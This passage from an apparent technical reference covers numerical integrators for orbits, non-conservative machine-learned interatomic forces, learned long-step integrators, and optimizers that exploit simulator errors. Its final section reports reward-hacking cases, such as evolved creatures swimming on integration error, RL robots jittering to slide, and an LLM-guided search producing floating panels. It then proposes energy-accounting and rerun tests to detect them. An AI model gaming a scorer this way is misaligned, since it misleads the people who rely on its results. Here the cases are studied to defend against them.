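High-accuracy integrators are also used to fit orbits to observations. *A High-Precision, Differentiable Code for Solar System Ephemerides* (Cassese, Rice and Lu, 2025) describes jorbit, a program built on the IAS15 algorithm. The Gaia spacecraft measures asteroids so precisely that an error of about 100 metres in the position of a main-belt asteroid could matter, so the integrator has to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁰ over five years. Astronomers have observed even the earliest known asteroids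 for at most a few hundred orbital periods, so the integrations are short and computing time is a secondary concern.

### Exact reversibility

Verlet took a different approach to round-off, which breaks the time symmetry of Verlet's method, as Toxvaerd and colleagues' reversed liquid showed. Levesque and Verlet (1993), in *Molecular dynamics and time reversibility*, restored the symmetry by storing positions as whole numbers on a very fine grid:

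qₙ₊₁ = 2qₙ − qₙ₋₁ + [h²·a(qₙ)],

where a is the acceleration and the square brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number. Adding and subtracting whole numbers is exact. The rounded term depends only on qₙ, so it is the same in both directions, and running the program backwards recovers every earlier position to the last digit. Levesque and Verlet used the method to show that systems of many particles typically evolve in a one-way fashion even though the underlying laws are reversible. With exact reversibility, nobody could blame the one-way behaviour on rounding.

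The 1993 method is impractical for planets because it is only second-order. Rein and Tamayo (2017) estimate that it would need a step of about 70 seconds to simulate the solar system to one part in 10¹⁰. Their integrator, JANUS, stores velocities as whole numbers too, and combines several leapfrog steps of different lengths into one step of up to tenth order. In one test, they let 1,000 particles collapse under their own gravity for 500 steps, then reversed the velocities. JANUS returned every particle exactly to its starting point, while ordinary leapfrog did not.

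In most integrators, rounding can send two different states to the same next state. A chaotic orbit that lands on one of its earlier states would then repeat forever. JANUS also prevents this merging, because every state has exactly one predecessor.

JANUS still rounds the forces and has truncation error, so reversibility does not make its orbits accurate. Reversibility also makes the round-trip test useless, for the same reason as with Verlet's method. In 24 JANUS simulations of the solar system over 300 million years, the energy error stayed around 10⁻¹⁰, but each run took 41 days. The Wisdom–Holman map typically takes steps ten times as long, and each step takes about the same time to compute. Rein and Tamayo acknowledge that other integrators' consistent results suggest that exact reversibility is rarely essential.

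### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it prevents | Errors that remain | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom–Holman map | Energy drift from truncation error | Slightly altered orbits, step-size resonances, round-off | 12 to 20 steps per orbit for many purposes, over 400 for Hayes's chaos tests |
| High-order Störmer code | Significant truncation error in energy and position | Random round-off | 1,000 steps per orbit of the fastest planet |
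| IAS15 | The same, including in close encounters | Random round-off | 1,500 force calculations per orbit |
| JANUS | Loss of reversibility, merging of different orbits | Truncation error, rounded forces | 10 times the map's computing time |

Extra digits of precision have limited benefits for chaotic systems. *Validating direct solvers for Newton's gravitational N-body problem* (2026) compares simulations in different number formats and attributes the differences between them to accumulated round-off, which chaos magnifies exponentially. If errors grow by a factor of e every 5 million years, as in the inner solar system, each extra decimal digit extends how long a planet's position can be predicted by only about 12 million years. Going from 16 digits to 32 would add less than 200 million years.

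No integrator can make up for uncertain starting positions either. *Numerical analysis of Lyapunov Times for Trans-Neptunian Objects and Main-Belt Asteroids* (2026) therefore simulates several clones of each body with slightly different orbits, and classifies the body as stable or unstable only when all its clones give the same result.

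## Spurious heating from machine-learned forces

Simulations of planets compute forces from Newton's law of gravity, while simulations of atoms have traditionally computed them by differentiating a simple energy formula such as the Lennard-Jones potential. Over the past decade, many chemists have switched to neural networks, some of which produce forces that are not the gradient of any energy. With such forces, Verlet's method no longer keeps the energy error bounded, and simulated water can heat up by several degrees per picosecond.

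### Why some models skip the energy

Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces between atoms but are far too slow to repeat at every step of a long simulation. Researchers therefore run them for a large set of atomic arrangements and train a machine-learned potential to reproduce the results. In the design Jörg Behler and Michele Parrinello introduced in 2007, a neural network assigns each atom an energy that depends on its surroundings, and the potential energy is the sum of these atomic energies. Newer "universal" models cover most of the periodic table.

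To get the forces, a program usually differentiates the network's energy by working backwards through all of its operations, which makes the forces conservative by construction. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) explains why this is slower than calculating the energy alone. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and each multiplication in the forward pass requires one or two more of similar size in the backward pass. Calculating the energy and forces therefore takes two to three times as long as calculating the energy alone, and training takes about three times as long.

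A direct-force model avoids the backward pass by predicting the force on each atom as a separate output. In a test on 64 water molecules, one step took 8.6 milliseconds with the direct version of the PET model and 19.4 with the conservative version, a difference that adds up to a large saving over millions of steps. Direct models also train faster, so a developer can use more data for the same money.

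Orbital Materials, which developed the direct-force model Orb, accepts in *Orb* (2024) that conservative models are better in principle, but argues that the best *learned* model need not be conservative. This had some precedent, since many developers had already stopped building rotational symmetry into their networks and let the networks learn it from rotated examples. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that such models match the accuracy of symmetric ones on large datasets, and that their remaining faults are easy to correct.

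Energy conservation is harder to learn this way. A developer can rotate a training example, but no similar operation turns one example of a conservative force into another. Conservation is a condition on how the forces change with the atoms' positions, and checking it fully for N atoms takes about 3N extra evaluations. Orb subtracts any net force and net torque from its predictions, but this constrains only six combinations of the 3N force components, and the rest can still do net work around a closed loop.

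### A force with no energy behind it

A mass on a spring that can move in a plane shows what goes wrong. In units where the mass and angular frequency are both 1, suppose that a learned force contains a small sideways error of relative size ε:

F_x = −x − ε·y

F_y = −y + ε·x

The sideways part of the force is not the gradient of any potential energy. If the mass circles anticlockwise at radius r, this part always pushes it forwards with a force of ε·r, doing 2πε·r² of work per circuit. The energy of the circular motion is r², so it grows by a fraction of about 2πε per circuit, or 2.5% if ε is 0.004. A mass circling clockwise loses energy at the same rate, but any small anticlockwise component in its motion grows and eventually dominates.

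This growth belongs to the exact solution of the equations. A shorter time step or a higher-order integrator would only reproduce it more accurately.

Verlet's method normally prevents drift because it follows a shadow Hamiltonian, a slightly altered energy function. Here the force is not conservative, so there is no energy function to alter and the kicks are not symplectic. The method is still time-symmetric, but this does not prevent drift. Reversing the velocities only turns the growing motion into a decaying one that retraces the computed path to its start.

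### Three ways to measure the problem

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained conservative and direct versions of the same models on quantum-mechanical data for liquid water, and also tested several ready-made models. Their first measure uses the Jacobian J, the table of how much each force component changes when each coordinate changes. For a conservative force, J is symmetric: moving atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as much as the same movement of B changes the force on A. They split off the antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2, and define

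λ = (size of the antisymmetric part) / (size of J),

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A conservative force has λ = 0. In the oscillator above, λ is almost exactly ε.

The direct models had small values of λ overall, but between atoms about 6 ångströms apart, the asymmetry was as large as the interaction itself. Slow movements that involve many molecules depend on such distant pairs, so the asymmetry affects them most in relative terms.

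For the second measure, they rotated and deformed one water molecule, returned it to its starting position, and added up the work done by the forces. With conservative models, the total was zero to machine precision. With direct models, it was as large as 410 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), positive or negative, compared with a typical thermal energy of about 26 meV at room temperature.

The third test was an NVE simulation of liquid water. The conservative models kept a steady temperature, and all the direct models drifted.

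| Direct-force model | λ | Work around the loop (meV) | Drift in NVE water |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, direct version | 0.004 | +132 | about 7 kelvin per picosecond |
| Orb-v2 | 0.015 | +15 | about 70 kelvin per picosecond |
| Equiformer | 0.017 | −241 | similar to PET |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct version | 0.032 | −410 | extremely fast |

(The loop test used a larger version of Equiformer than the other two.)

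The loop test predicts heating poorly, since Orb-v2 had the smallest error around the loop but heated ten times as fast as PET. The test's result depends on the path, so Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti give more weight to the simulations. λ predicts heating better, but only roughly, since Equiformer and Orb-v2 have nearly the same λ but heat at different rates.

At 7 kelvin per picosecond, water would warm by 70 kelvin in a run as short as Rahman's, which lasted 10 picoseconds. This heating is still much slower than the oscillator example suggests for λ = 0.004, probably because atoms in a liquid keep changing direction, so most of the spurious work cancels.

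The usual accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem. On the water data, the direct version of PET had only about 30% more force error than the conservative version, and part of that gap came from its shorter range. A direct prediction of the force on an atom uses only the information the network has gathered around that atom. Differentiating the energy also includes the energies of neighbouring atoms, which depend on their own surroundings. Orb-v2 was more accurate than two of the conservative models in the comparison, though it had also trained on more data.

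### What thermostats could repair

Most simulations have a thermostat to remove the heat. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti tested two main kinds at 300 kelvin. A Langevin thermostat applies friction and random kicks to each atom separately. A global thermostat rescales all the velocities together, with a random element that gives the correct distribution of energies when the forces are conservative. Each thermostat has a time constant that sets how quickly it acts, and a shorter time constant gives stronger control. The table gives the error in the average temperature, in kelvin.

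| Thermostat and time constant | PET direct, all atoms | PET direct, hydrogen / oxygen | Orb-v2, all atoms | Orb-v2, hydrogen / oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin, 1,000 fs | +12.8 | +11.2 / +16.2 | +51.0 | +60.4 / +33 |
| Langevin, 100 fs | +1.4 | +1.3 / +1.6 | +4.2 | +5.9 / +0.9 |
| Langevin, 10 fs | +0.1 | 0.0 / +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 / +0.1 |
| Global, 10 fs | +0.3 | −4.4 / +9.9 | +1.0 | +36.2 / −70 |

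The strongest Langevin thermostat fixed the temperature, but its friction slowed the diffusion of water molecules simulated with PET about fivefold. A simulation would need about five times as many steps to sample slow movements equally well, and the extra steps would take more computation than the direct forces save. The simulation also could not be used to measure the speed of molecular processes.

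The global thermostat hardly disturbs the motion, but it controls only the total kinetic energy, not how that energy is shared among the atoms. With Orb-v2, the average temperature was within 1 kelvin of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were more than 100 kelvin hotter than the oxygen atoms. Conservative PET had no significant imbalance under the same thermostat.

A more elaborate thermostat, which acts strongly on fast vibrations and barely affects slow motions, had worked well against ordinary integration errors. It failed with direct forces, and water simulated with PET averaged 524 kelvin and with Orb-v2 about 1,180 kelvin. This fits the Jacobian results, in which the forces are least conservative for slow motions.

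Direct forces also made it harder to find stable structures. A program that follows the forces downhill may never stop if it can gain energy each time it goes around a loop. With strict convergence criteria, Orb-v2 converged in 9% of attempts on liquid water and 1% on a set of distorted small molecules, while two conservative models converged in 83% to 94%.

### Combining the two kinds of force

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti still see a use for direct forces. They train a network on direct forces first, because that takes less computation, and then fine-tune its energy output so that the gradient of the energy matches the quantum-mechanical forces. This method reached the accuracy of a conservative model in about a third of the usual training time. The finished network can supply either direct forces or forces computed from the energy.

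During a simulation, the program uses the multiple-time-step method of 1992 to combine the direct and conservative forces. It applies the direct forces at every step, like the fast forces in a protein simulation. It treats the difference between the conservative and direct forces as the slow force and applies it as a correction every M steps.

With M = 8, the water simulations kept a steady temperature without a thermostat, and the hydrogen and oxygen temperatures agreed with the global thermostat on. The runs took about 18% longer than with direct forces alone, while using conservative forces at every step took 92% longer. With M = 16, the temperature drifted, which the paper attributes to resonances between the corrections and the fast vibrations.

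No theorem guarantees the good result at M = 8. The direct force and the correction add up to a conservative force, but neither is conservative by itself, so the individual kicks are not symplectic. A different material or a less accurate direct force could need a smaller M, so a short NVE run would be a sensible check.

The same fault can arise without a neural network that predicts forces directly. Immel, Drautz and Sutmann (2025), in *Conservative adaptive-precision interatomic potentials*, combined a fast potential with an accurate one, using the accurate one only around defects in a tungsten crystal. Although both potentials were conservative, blending their forces heated the crystal in an NVE simulation, because the blended force was not the gradient of any energy function. Blending the energies and computing the forces from the gradient of the result did conserve energy, but it introduced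 an extra force wherever the program switched between potentials, which made the forces slightly less accurate.

### Can a model learn to conserve energy?

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti expected the problem to shrink as models improved, because the target forces are conservative and a model that predicted them perfectly would also be conservative. Equiformer's results partly support this. Although it was a general-purpose model, it drifted no faster than a version of PET trained specifically on water. But it took 1.6 seconds per step, nearly 60 times as long as the conservative model MACE, so it lacked the speed advantage of other non-conservative models.

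More recent models offer a better test. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) examined 64 pretrained models, eight of which predict forces directly. One test stretches a bond and compares the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement. The best direct model, a version of Orb-v3, scored 0.21, while the conservative version with the same underlying network scored 0.82. A small direct model from the eSEN family scored 0.01, against 0.99 for its conservative counterpart. The direct models also did badly on three other conservation tests. They had therefore learned some conservation from the data, but much less than a model gets automatically when its forces are computed by differentiating its energy.

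Nearly all the direct models did well on a time-reversal test, in which the program runs a simulation forwards and then backwards. But Verlet's method passes this test with any force that depends only on position, as Hänseroth and Dreßler point out, so a researcher who relied on the test would miss the heating.

They don't conclude that direct forces are useless. When a chemist wants to screen many materials quickly, or can correct the forces periodically, the extra speed may be worth more than strict conservation. The objection is strongest for long simulations whose results depend on slow motion or small energy differences.

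### Conservative forces and NVE tests return

Many developers have since returned to conservative forces or offer them as an option. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026) notes that Orb-v2 had only direct forces, while Orb-v3 comes in both kinds. *Orb-v3* (2025) includes NVE simulations and recommends continuous, conservative forces for constant-energy work. Only one of the four variants it compares fully meets both conditions. Another computes its forces from an energy but includes at most 20 neighbours per atom, so the energy jumps slightly whenever an atom enters or leaves the neighbour list. Its total energy drifts for the same reason as with a potential that has an abrupt cutoff. The variant that combines direct forces with the 20-neighbour limit drifts the most.

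Papers about other features now also report NVE tests. In *EquiFiLM*, Sahel-Schackis, Nomura and colleagues (2026) adapted a conservative model to water with added electric charge. To check that the new component still conserved energy, they brought the water to 300 kelvin, switched off the thermostat and ran it for another 1.5 picoseconds. The energy drifted by at most 0.010 meV per atom. The direct version of PET would have gained more than 1 meV per atom in that time, so the test is sensitive enough to detect heating of that kind.

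The test is too short to rule out slower drift. If the energy kept rising by 0.010 meV every 1.5 picoseconds, the water would warm by roughly 25 kelvin per nanosecond. The energy fluctuated by much more than 0.010 meV during the test, so the rise may be noise, but only a longer run could show that.

A model can also conserve energy perfectly and still give the wrong results, because the energy it conserves may be wrong. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that this can happen even when average errors in energy and force are extremely small. In one construction, the learned potential of a simple crystal is correct everywhere except in a region that the real crystal almost never visits, where it has a false energy well. If a simulation starts inside the well, the time it takes to escape grows exponentially with the number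 of atoms. A second version of the proof starts the simulation from training examples that the model fits exactly. These are constructed worst cases, and Ananth and Yue do not claim that any existing model behaves this way. They show that small average test errors cannot, in general, guarantee correct results.

### Learned integrators with long steps

Some researchers have trained networks to replace the integrator, rather than only to predict forces directly. In *FlashMD*, Bigi, Kristiadi and colleagues (2025) used short Verlet simulations to train a network that predicts every atom's position and momentum after one long time step. For a small peptide in water, the network reproduced the main features of the molecule's flexibility with steps of 16 femtoseconds, while the ordinary simulation needed steps of 0.5 femtoseconds. For an aluminium surface, they used steps of 64 femtoseconds.

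FlashMD shares the faults of direct forces, since nothing in the network makes its predictions symplectic. Without correction, its energy drifts strongly in constant-energy runs. The program can rescale the momenta after each stride to restore the total energy, but this doesn't ensure that the energy is distributed correctly. In water at 450 kelvin with a global thermostat, the universal model with a 1-femtosecond stride left oxygen 59 kelvin too cold and hydrogen 28 kelvin too hot, even with the energy correction. With a 16-femtosecond stride, the errors were below 10 kelvin, possibly because the model makes a sixteenth as many predictions in the same simulated time.

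Bigi, Kristiadi and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to accept here than in direct-force models because the potential speedup is much larger. They recommend the method mainly for exploratory work on slow processes.

A learned integrator can be symplectic if it derives the whole step from a single function, much as a conservative model derives all its forces from one energy. Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025), in *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, train a network to represent a function S of the average momentum p̄ and average position q̄ over the step. The changes in momentum and position are then

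Δp = −∂S/∂q̄

Δq = ∂S/∂p̄.

Any smooth S gives a symplectic step, and making S the same for p̄ and −p̄ makes the step time-symmetric. For the unit oscillator, the correct function is

S = 2·tan(h/2)·H(p̄, q̄),

where h is the time step. This gives the exact motion for any step shorter than half a period, whereas Verlet's method becomes unstable at a little under a third of a period.

The averages depend on the new position and momentum, which the program hasn't yet computed, so it starts from a direct prediction like FlashMD's and improves it by repeated substitution. More rounds bring the step closer to symplectic but take longer.

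In an NVE simulation of liquid argon with 16-femtosecond steps, the direct predictor heated the liquid rapidly, while the symplectic one conserved energy well. For water with 2-femtosecond steps, each additional round reduced the energy drift and the temperature gap between oxygen and hydrogen. In the most demanding test, a glassy alloy of germanium and tellurium with 30-femtosecond steps, 16 rounds removed the temperature imbalance.

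The symplectic version needs both differentiation and repeated evaluations, so it gives up part of the speedup. It was still about six times as fast as an ordinary simulation of aluminium with a machine-learned potential. It saves no time for argon or water with a traditional formula, because those forces already take very little compute. A symplectic network can still be inaccurate. The simulation follows some shadow Hamiltonian, and how closely that resembles the real one depends on the training.

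Ripken, Plainer and colleagues (2026) enforced conservation outside the network in *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps*. Their model learns to predict the average velocity and force over a coming interval. It trains only on separate snapshots of atoms and the forces on them, without simulated trajectories, so training on quantum-mechanical data takes much less computation. After each step, the program adjusts the momenta to restore the total energy and angular momentum. The model simulated a small peptide accurately with 12-femtosecond steps, but some long runs with steps of around 10 femtoseconds became unstable, and the error in a single step did not reliably predict which ones.

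Ripken and colleagues describe NVE simulation as an "absolute stress test" because it has no thermostat to absorb errors. But an integrator that resets the energy after every step will show a flat energy curve even if its predictions are bad. For such integrators, separate temperatures for each element are more informative than the total energy.

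## What changes when an optimizer searches the simulator

A chemist or an astronomer sets up a simulation and watches what the atoms or planets do. In robotics and artificial evolution, by contrast, an optimizer proposes a behaviour, the simulator runs it, a scoring rule grades the result, and the optimizer adjusts the behaviour to raise the score. After thousands of rounds, the score alone doesn't show whether the winning behaviour does the task well or exploits an error in the simulator.

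### Creatures that swam on integration error

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published a system that evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. A small neural network in each creature applied torques at its joints. The program simulated each creature for about ten seconds, scored it on a task such as swimming, and bred the next generation from the highest-scoring creatures.

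In Sims's early swimming experiments, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Lehman, Clune and colleagues trace this to the integrator in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts. The simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors in fast motion.

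The oscillator from the first section suggests why twitching worked. With explicit Euler, the fraction of energy gained per step grows as the square of the frequency, so a body part that vibrates ten times as fast gains a fraction a hundred times as large. Tests on slow, ordinary movements would have revealed little of this energy gain.

Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even round-off errors. By then his simulator used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that estimated its error and adjusted the step size accordingly. That method isn't symplectic, but a ten-second trial took only about 300 to 1,500 steps, too few for slow energy drift to matter. The error in each step had to stay small, though, even during violent motion.

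In a later project, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these would be more stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which in effect gave the optimizer control of the time step. The steps became so long that the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. Pushing the cells back out added spurious energy, which let the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers then set a minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for the time step.

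Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine, a general-purpose program for simulating bodies, joints and contacts. They used time steps of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for steps that long, and numerical errors built up until the body parts flew in all directions. Shorter steps would have made the simulation more stable but slower. Taylor and Massey instead counted the engine's warnings and discarded creatures that caused too many or whose parts moved implausibly fast. They found weaknesses in every engine they tried and thought that evolution would "almost inevitably" run into them. Their checks removed creatures that exploded, but could have missed a creature that gained a little false energy with every stroke.

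### Recent exploits

Reinforcement learning, which improves a robot's control rule (its policy) by trial and error, produces similar results. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot and a matching simulation in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. In early experiments, some policies earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet so that it slid forwards. The real robot could not move this way. To reproduce the fault, the team sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watched whether the robot slid. They fixed it by changing the softness and damping of the simulated contacts. The simulation already used the integrator that MuJoCo's documentation recommends.

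They also trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried about ten of them on the real robot. All walked in the right direction, but the one with the highest simulated score ranked sixth on the robot. Simulator errors too small to stop a policy from working can still lead an optimizer to select a policy that isn't the best.

A student at the University of Tsukuba used a genetic algorithm to evolve soft robots. According to the lab's post *EC surprising us again* (2026), the graph of the best score over the generations looked normal, rising and then levelling off, but a video showed that the winning robot had exploited a bug in the physics to fly away. The post doesn't identify the bug.

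An optimizer can exploit numerical errors even in a simulator that has no time integrator. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, had a language model write and revise programs that generate shapes for solar panels. An optics simulator scored each shape by the energy it would collect in a day. The first winners had panels floating in mid-air, because nothing in the scoring required supports. After a patch ruled that out, the search produced stacks of panels separated by gaps of less than a millimetre. The simulator's floating-point checks missed such thin obstacles, so in the simulation the same light could reach several panels. After further patches, the best design with the same panel area as an open cube, an earlier human design, collected 2.9% more energy than the cube.

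*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 surprises from machine learning, some of them several years old. In a hide-and-seek game built in MuJoCo, the hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the walls at the right angle. The seekers rode on top of boxes because the game let them apply a force to themselves even when off the ground. Pushing ramps through walls relied on how the engine handled contacts, but riding boxes needed no numerical error because it followed from how the designers had modelled the agents' movement.

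Dharna and colleagues also include a 2018 case in which a neural network had learned to imitate a video game. A policy trained inside this imitation found movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. The movements worked only because they took the network into situations unlike its training data. A learned simulator may be wrong in many such situations, and ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to include them.

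### Averages and extremes

In a simulation of atoms or planets, nothing steers the motion toward states where the integrator is inaccurate. Chemists also mostly study averages over the many states a liquid passes through, so a rare error has little effect on their results. But an optimizer searches for the highest score, and a rare error that raises the score can determine what it finds.

Suppose that one behaviour in 10,000 benefits from an integration error and scores ten times as much as the rest. The error raises the average score by only 0.09%. But an optimizer that tries 20,000 independent behaviours has about an 86% chance of finding at least one that benefits, and will keep it. Taylor and Massey's longer runs tried more than 20,000 creatures. Real optimizers may be more likely to exploit the error than this estimate implies, because they also refine behaviours that benefit only slightly.

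Robots also break the conditions under which Verlet's method keeps the energy error bounded. A motor adds and removes energy, so the system is not closed. If the motor's controller responds to velocity, as most do, its force is not conservative either. Contact forces appear almost instantly when a foot touches the floor. Friction removes energy, so constant total energy is no longer a check on the simulation.

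But friction also offers some protection, because false energy builds up only if the agent gains it faster than friction removes it. An orbiting planet has almost no friction to remove such energy.

Controlling the motion can also turn random errors into systematic ones. In Cottrell and Tupper's model of colliding particles, gains and losses of up to about 4% per collision largely cancelled because their timing was effectively random. An agent that can time its footsteps could choose the timing that gains energy. If it gained 4% at each of 100 contacts, its energy would grow about fiftyfold. Cottrell and Tupper's test was deliberately severe, and a careful robot simulation should allow much smaller gains, but the optimizer would still favour the contacts that add energy.

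### A motor that recovers more than it puts in

Verlet's method does not prevent an agent with a motor from exploiting a simulation, even when the forces are smooth and the time step is fixed. The following calculation, original to this reference, shows why.

An agent pushes a unit mass along a line in a potential U(q), where q is the position and p the momentum. Its motor adds a constant force u, which can change only between Verlet steps. While u stays the same, the mass moves in the combined potential U(q) − u·q, so the method almost exactly conserves the shadow Hamiltonian for that potential:

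p²/2 + U − u·q + h²·[p²·U″/12 − (U′ − u)²/24] + terms in h⁴.

Now let E* be the same expression with u = 0, which is the shadow energy of the mass without a motor:

E* = p²/2 + U + h²·[p²·U″/12 − (U′)²/24].

Expanding the square (U′ − u)² shows that, while u is constant,

ΔE* = u·Δq − (h²/12)·u·ΔU′,

where Δ stands for the change over that period, and the error is again of order h⁴. The first term on the right is the work that the motor does on the mass. The second is an error caused by the finite step.

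Suppose the agent switches the motor through several values of u and brings the mass back to its starting position and momentum. E* depends only on position and momentum, so it also returns to its starting value. Adding up all the periods gives the motor's net work over the cycle:

W = Σ u·Δq = (h²/12)·Σ u·ΔU′(q), up to terms of order h⁴.

In exact physics W is zero, because the mass ends with the energy it started with. For a linear spring, W is zero in the simulation too, because U′ is proportional to q. This makes the right-hand side a small multiple of W itself, so the equation holds only if W = 0. For a nonlinear spring, W is generally not zero in the simulation.

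In this example, the spring stiffens as it stretches, with U = q²/2 + q⁴/4 and U′ = q + q³. The mass starts at q = 0, moving outwards with an energy of 2.5. The motor is either off or pushing outwards with u = 1.

| Part of the cycle | Motor force u | Work u·Δq | u·ΔU′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outwards from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.625 |
| Outwards to the turning point, then back to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
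| Inwards from 1.5 to 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2.875 |
| Inwards through 0, then back to 0 from the other side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | −2.25 |

With exact physics, the motor puts in 0.5 units of energy on the way out and recovers 0.5 on the way back. In the simulation, W = −2.25·h²/12, or about −0.0019 at h = 0.1. The motor recovers slightly more than it put in, even though the mass is back where it started. (The positions in the table are those of the exact cycle. In the simulation, the agent would have to shift the switching points slightly to close the cycle, and they would have to fall at the ends of steps.)

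In other cycles, W is positive and the motor loses energy. But Verlet's method is time-symmetric, so the agent can run such a cycle backwards by applying the same forces in reverse order. Every Δq and ΔU′ then changes sign, and so does W, so the motor gains energy instead.

The cause is the same as for the oscillator whose step alternated between 0.1 and 0.2. Each setting of the motor has its own shadow Hamiltonian, and the simulation conserves it only while that setting lasts. An agent that chooses when to switch settings can make the differences between the shadow Hamiltonians add up.

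The exploit adds only 0.075% of the starting energy per cycle, whereas explicit Euler with the same step adds 87% per oscillation to the unit oscillator. A motor that pushed outwards over the first half-unit of distance would add over 250 times as much energy as the exploit. An optimizer would therefore gain little from the exploit unless the motor were very weak or the score penalised energy use, as it does in many robot training schemes.

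The gain increases with the square of the time step h and is larger where the force changes steeply with position, as at a contact. Suppose the floor acts as a stiff spring on which the mass would vibrate at angular frequency ω. An agent could push into the floor and do the compensating work in the air. The formula gives a gain of about (hω)²/12 of the work done against the floor, which is 0.3% at hω = 0.2 and 8% at hω = 1. These figures are rough because the floor's force starts abruptly and the theory assumes smooth forces.

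### Testing a winning behaviour

The usual energy test runs the simulator without motors or friction and checks that the energy stays within a band. This test is worth running because it would expose explicit Euler at once, much as NVE runs exposed the non-conservative learned forces. But the driven mass would pass it with the motor off. With motors on, the program should check that the change in the robot's energy equals the work done by the motors and other outside forces, minus the losses to friction and damping. In the driven-mass example, the two sides would differ by 0.0019 per cycle. The program has to measure the work as force times the distance actually moved, since an estimate from the commanded motion could hide an error of that size.

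An energy account would also catch much cruder faults. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which simulated robots put objects into containers. In one trial, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, adding 2.4 joules while the robot wasn't touching it. The jump was accidental, and the benchmark counted the trial as a failure. But an optimizer rewarded for throwing could have exploited the same fault.

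Rerunning the winning behaviour with half the time step tests the integrator more directly. The driven mass's false gain would fall to a quarter, while an honest gain would hardly change. Changing the integrator can be even more revealing. For the form of Verlet's method that begins and ends each step with half a drift, the same derivation gives

W = −(h²/6)·Σ u·ΔU′(q).

The gain has changed sign and doubled in magnitude, so a cycle tuned to extract energy under one form would lose energy under the other.

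For contact errors, a shorter step may make the result worse. In Zhou and colleagues' trials, the physics engine PhysX falsely detected an overlap between the can and the basket, typically of 21.5 millimetres, and separated them in one 4-millisecond step, which takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second. If PhysX also removed the overlap in one 2-millisecond step, the speed would double. The rerun would still reveal a problem, but shortening the step further would not fix it.

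A changed result does not prove that the original behaviour was an exploit either. Zhou and colleagues' program SimuGuard records the motor commands at every physics step, so it can replay a trial exactly and change one setting just before the suspicious event. Limiting how fast PhysX separates overlapping bodies turned 18 of 21 failed trials with a can into successes. But when they kept the limit on throughout new trials of a different task, the success rate fell from 90% to 50%, because the limit had altered the task. Replaying recorded commands is best for finding the cause of a particular event. Testing whether a policy works in the altered simulator requires running the policy there, so that it can respond to what happens.

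Running the policy in a second physics engine tests more than the integrator. Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (*Around the World*, 2026) trained a policy for a 270-gram walking robot in one engine with a 2-millisecond step. Before using it on the real robot, they ran it in two other engines, one of which had a 1-millisecond step and a different model of the motors. They describe the robot as light enough to be near the range where simulated motors behave differently depending on how the program applies their forces.

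The optimizer can also encounter several engines during training. In *PaletteSim* (2026), a neural simulator learned contact behaviour from several physics engines and varied it between training episodes. A humanoid robot trained this way followed commanded paths with 25.9% less position error than one trained in a single engine. This is consistent with varied contacts making exploits less rewarding, but the experiment measured walking accuracy and did not look for exploits. The two simulators also differed in other ways. The optimizer can still exploit any error that all the engines share.

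Reversal tests were informative for the Digital Orrery, but they work poorly for simulators searched by an optimizer. With Verlet's method, the driven mass would pass a reversal test no matter how much false energy the agent had extracted. A robot with friction would fail the test even if the simulated physics were exact, because friction prevents it from retracing its path.

Other things besides energy are worth watching. The Tsukuba robot's flight was obvious on video but didn't show in the graph of scores. Video missed the can's sudden acceleration, which lasted one physics step and fell between two frames. SimuGuard therefore looks for objects that, on contact, start moving faster than the robot or gravity can explain. People still had to check its warnings, because fewer than a third were correct on two of the benchmarks.

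Learned simulators need to be tested over simulations as long as those the optimizer will run. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that ranking simulators by one-step error put them in the wrong order, and recommends measuring error at least eight steps ahead. It also recommends running a trusted policy in the learned simulator and comparing the result with a physics engine's before training a new policy. But the trusted policy may never visit the states an optimizer would exploit, so the new policy needs checking too. In that study, forcing the simulator to obey a relation that was only approximately true made its error 2.3 times as large, which is a reason to be cautious about corrections that reset the energy after each step.

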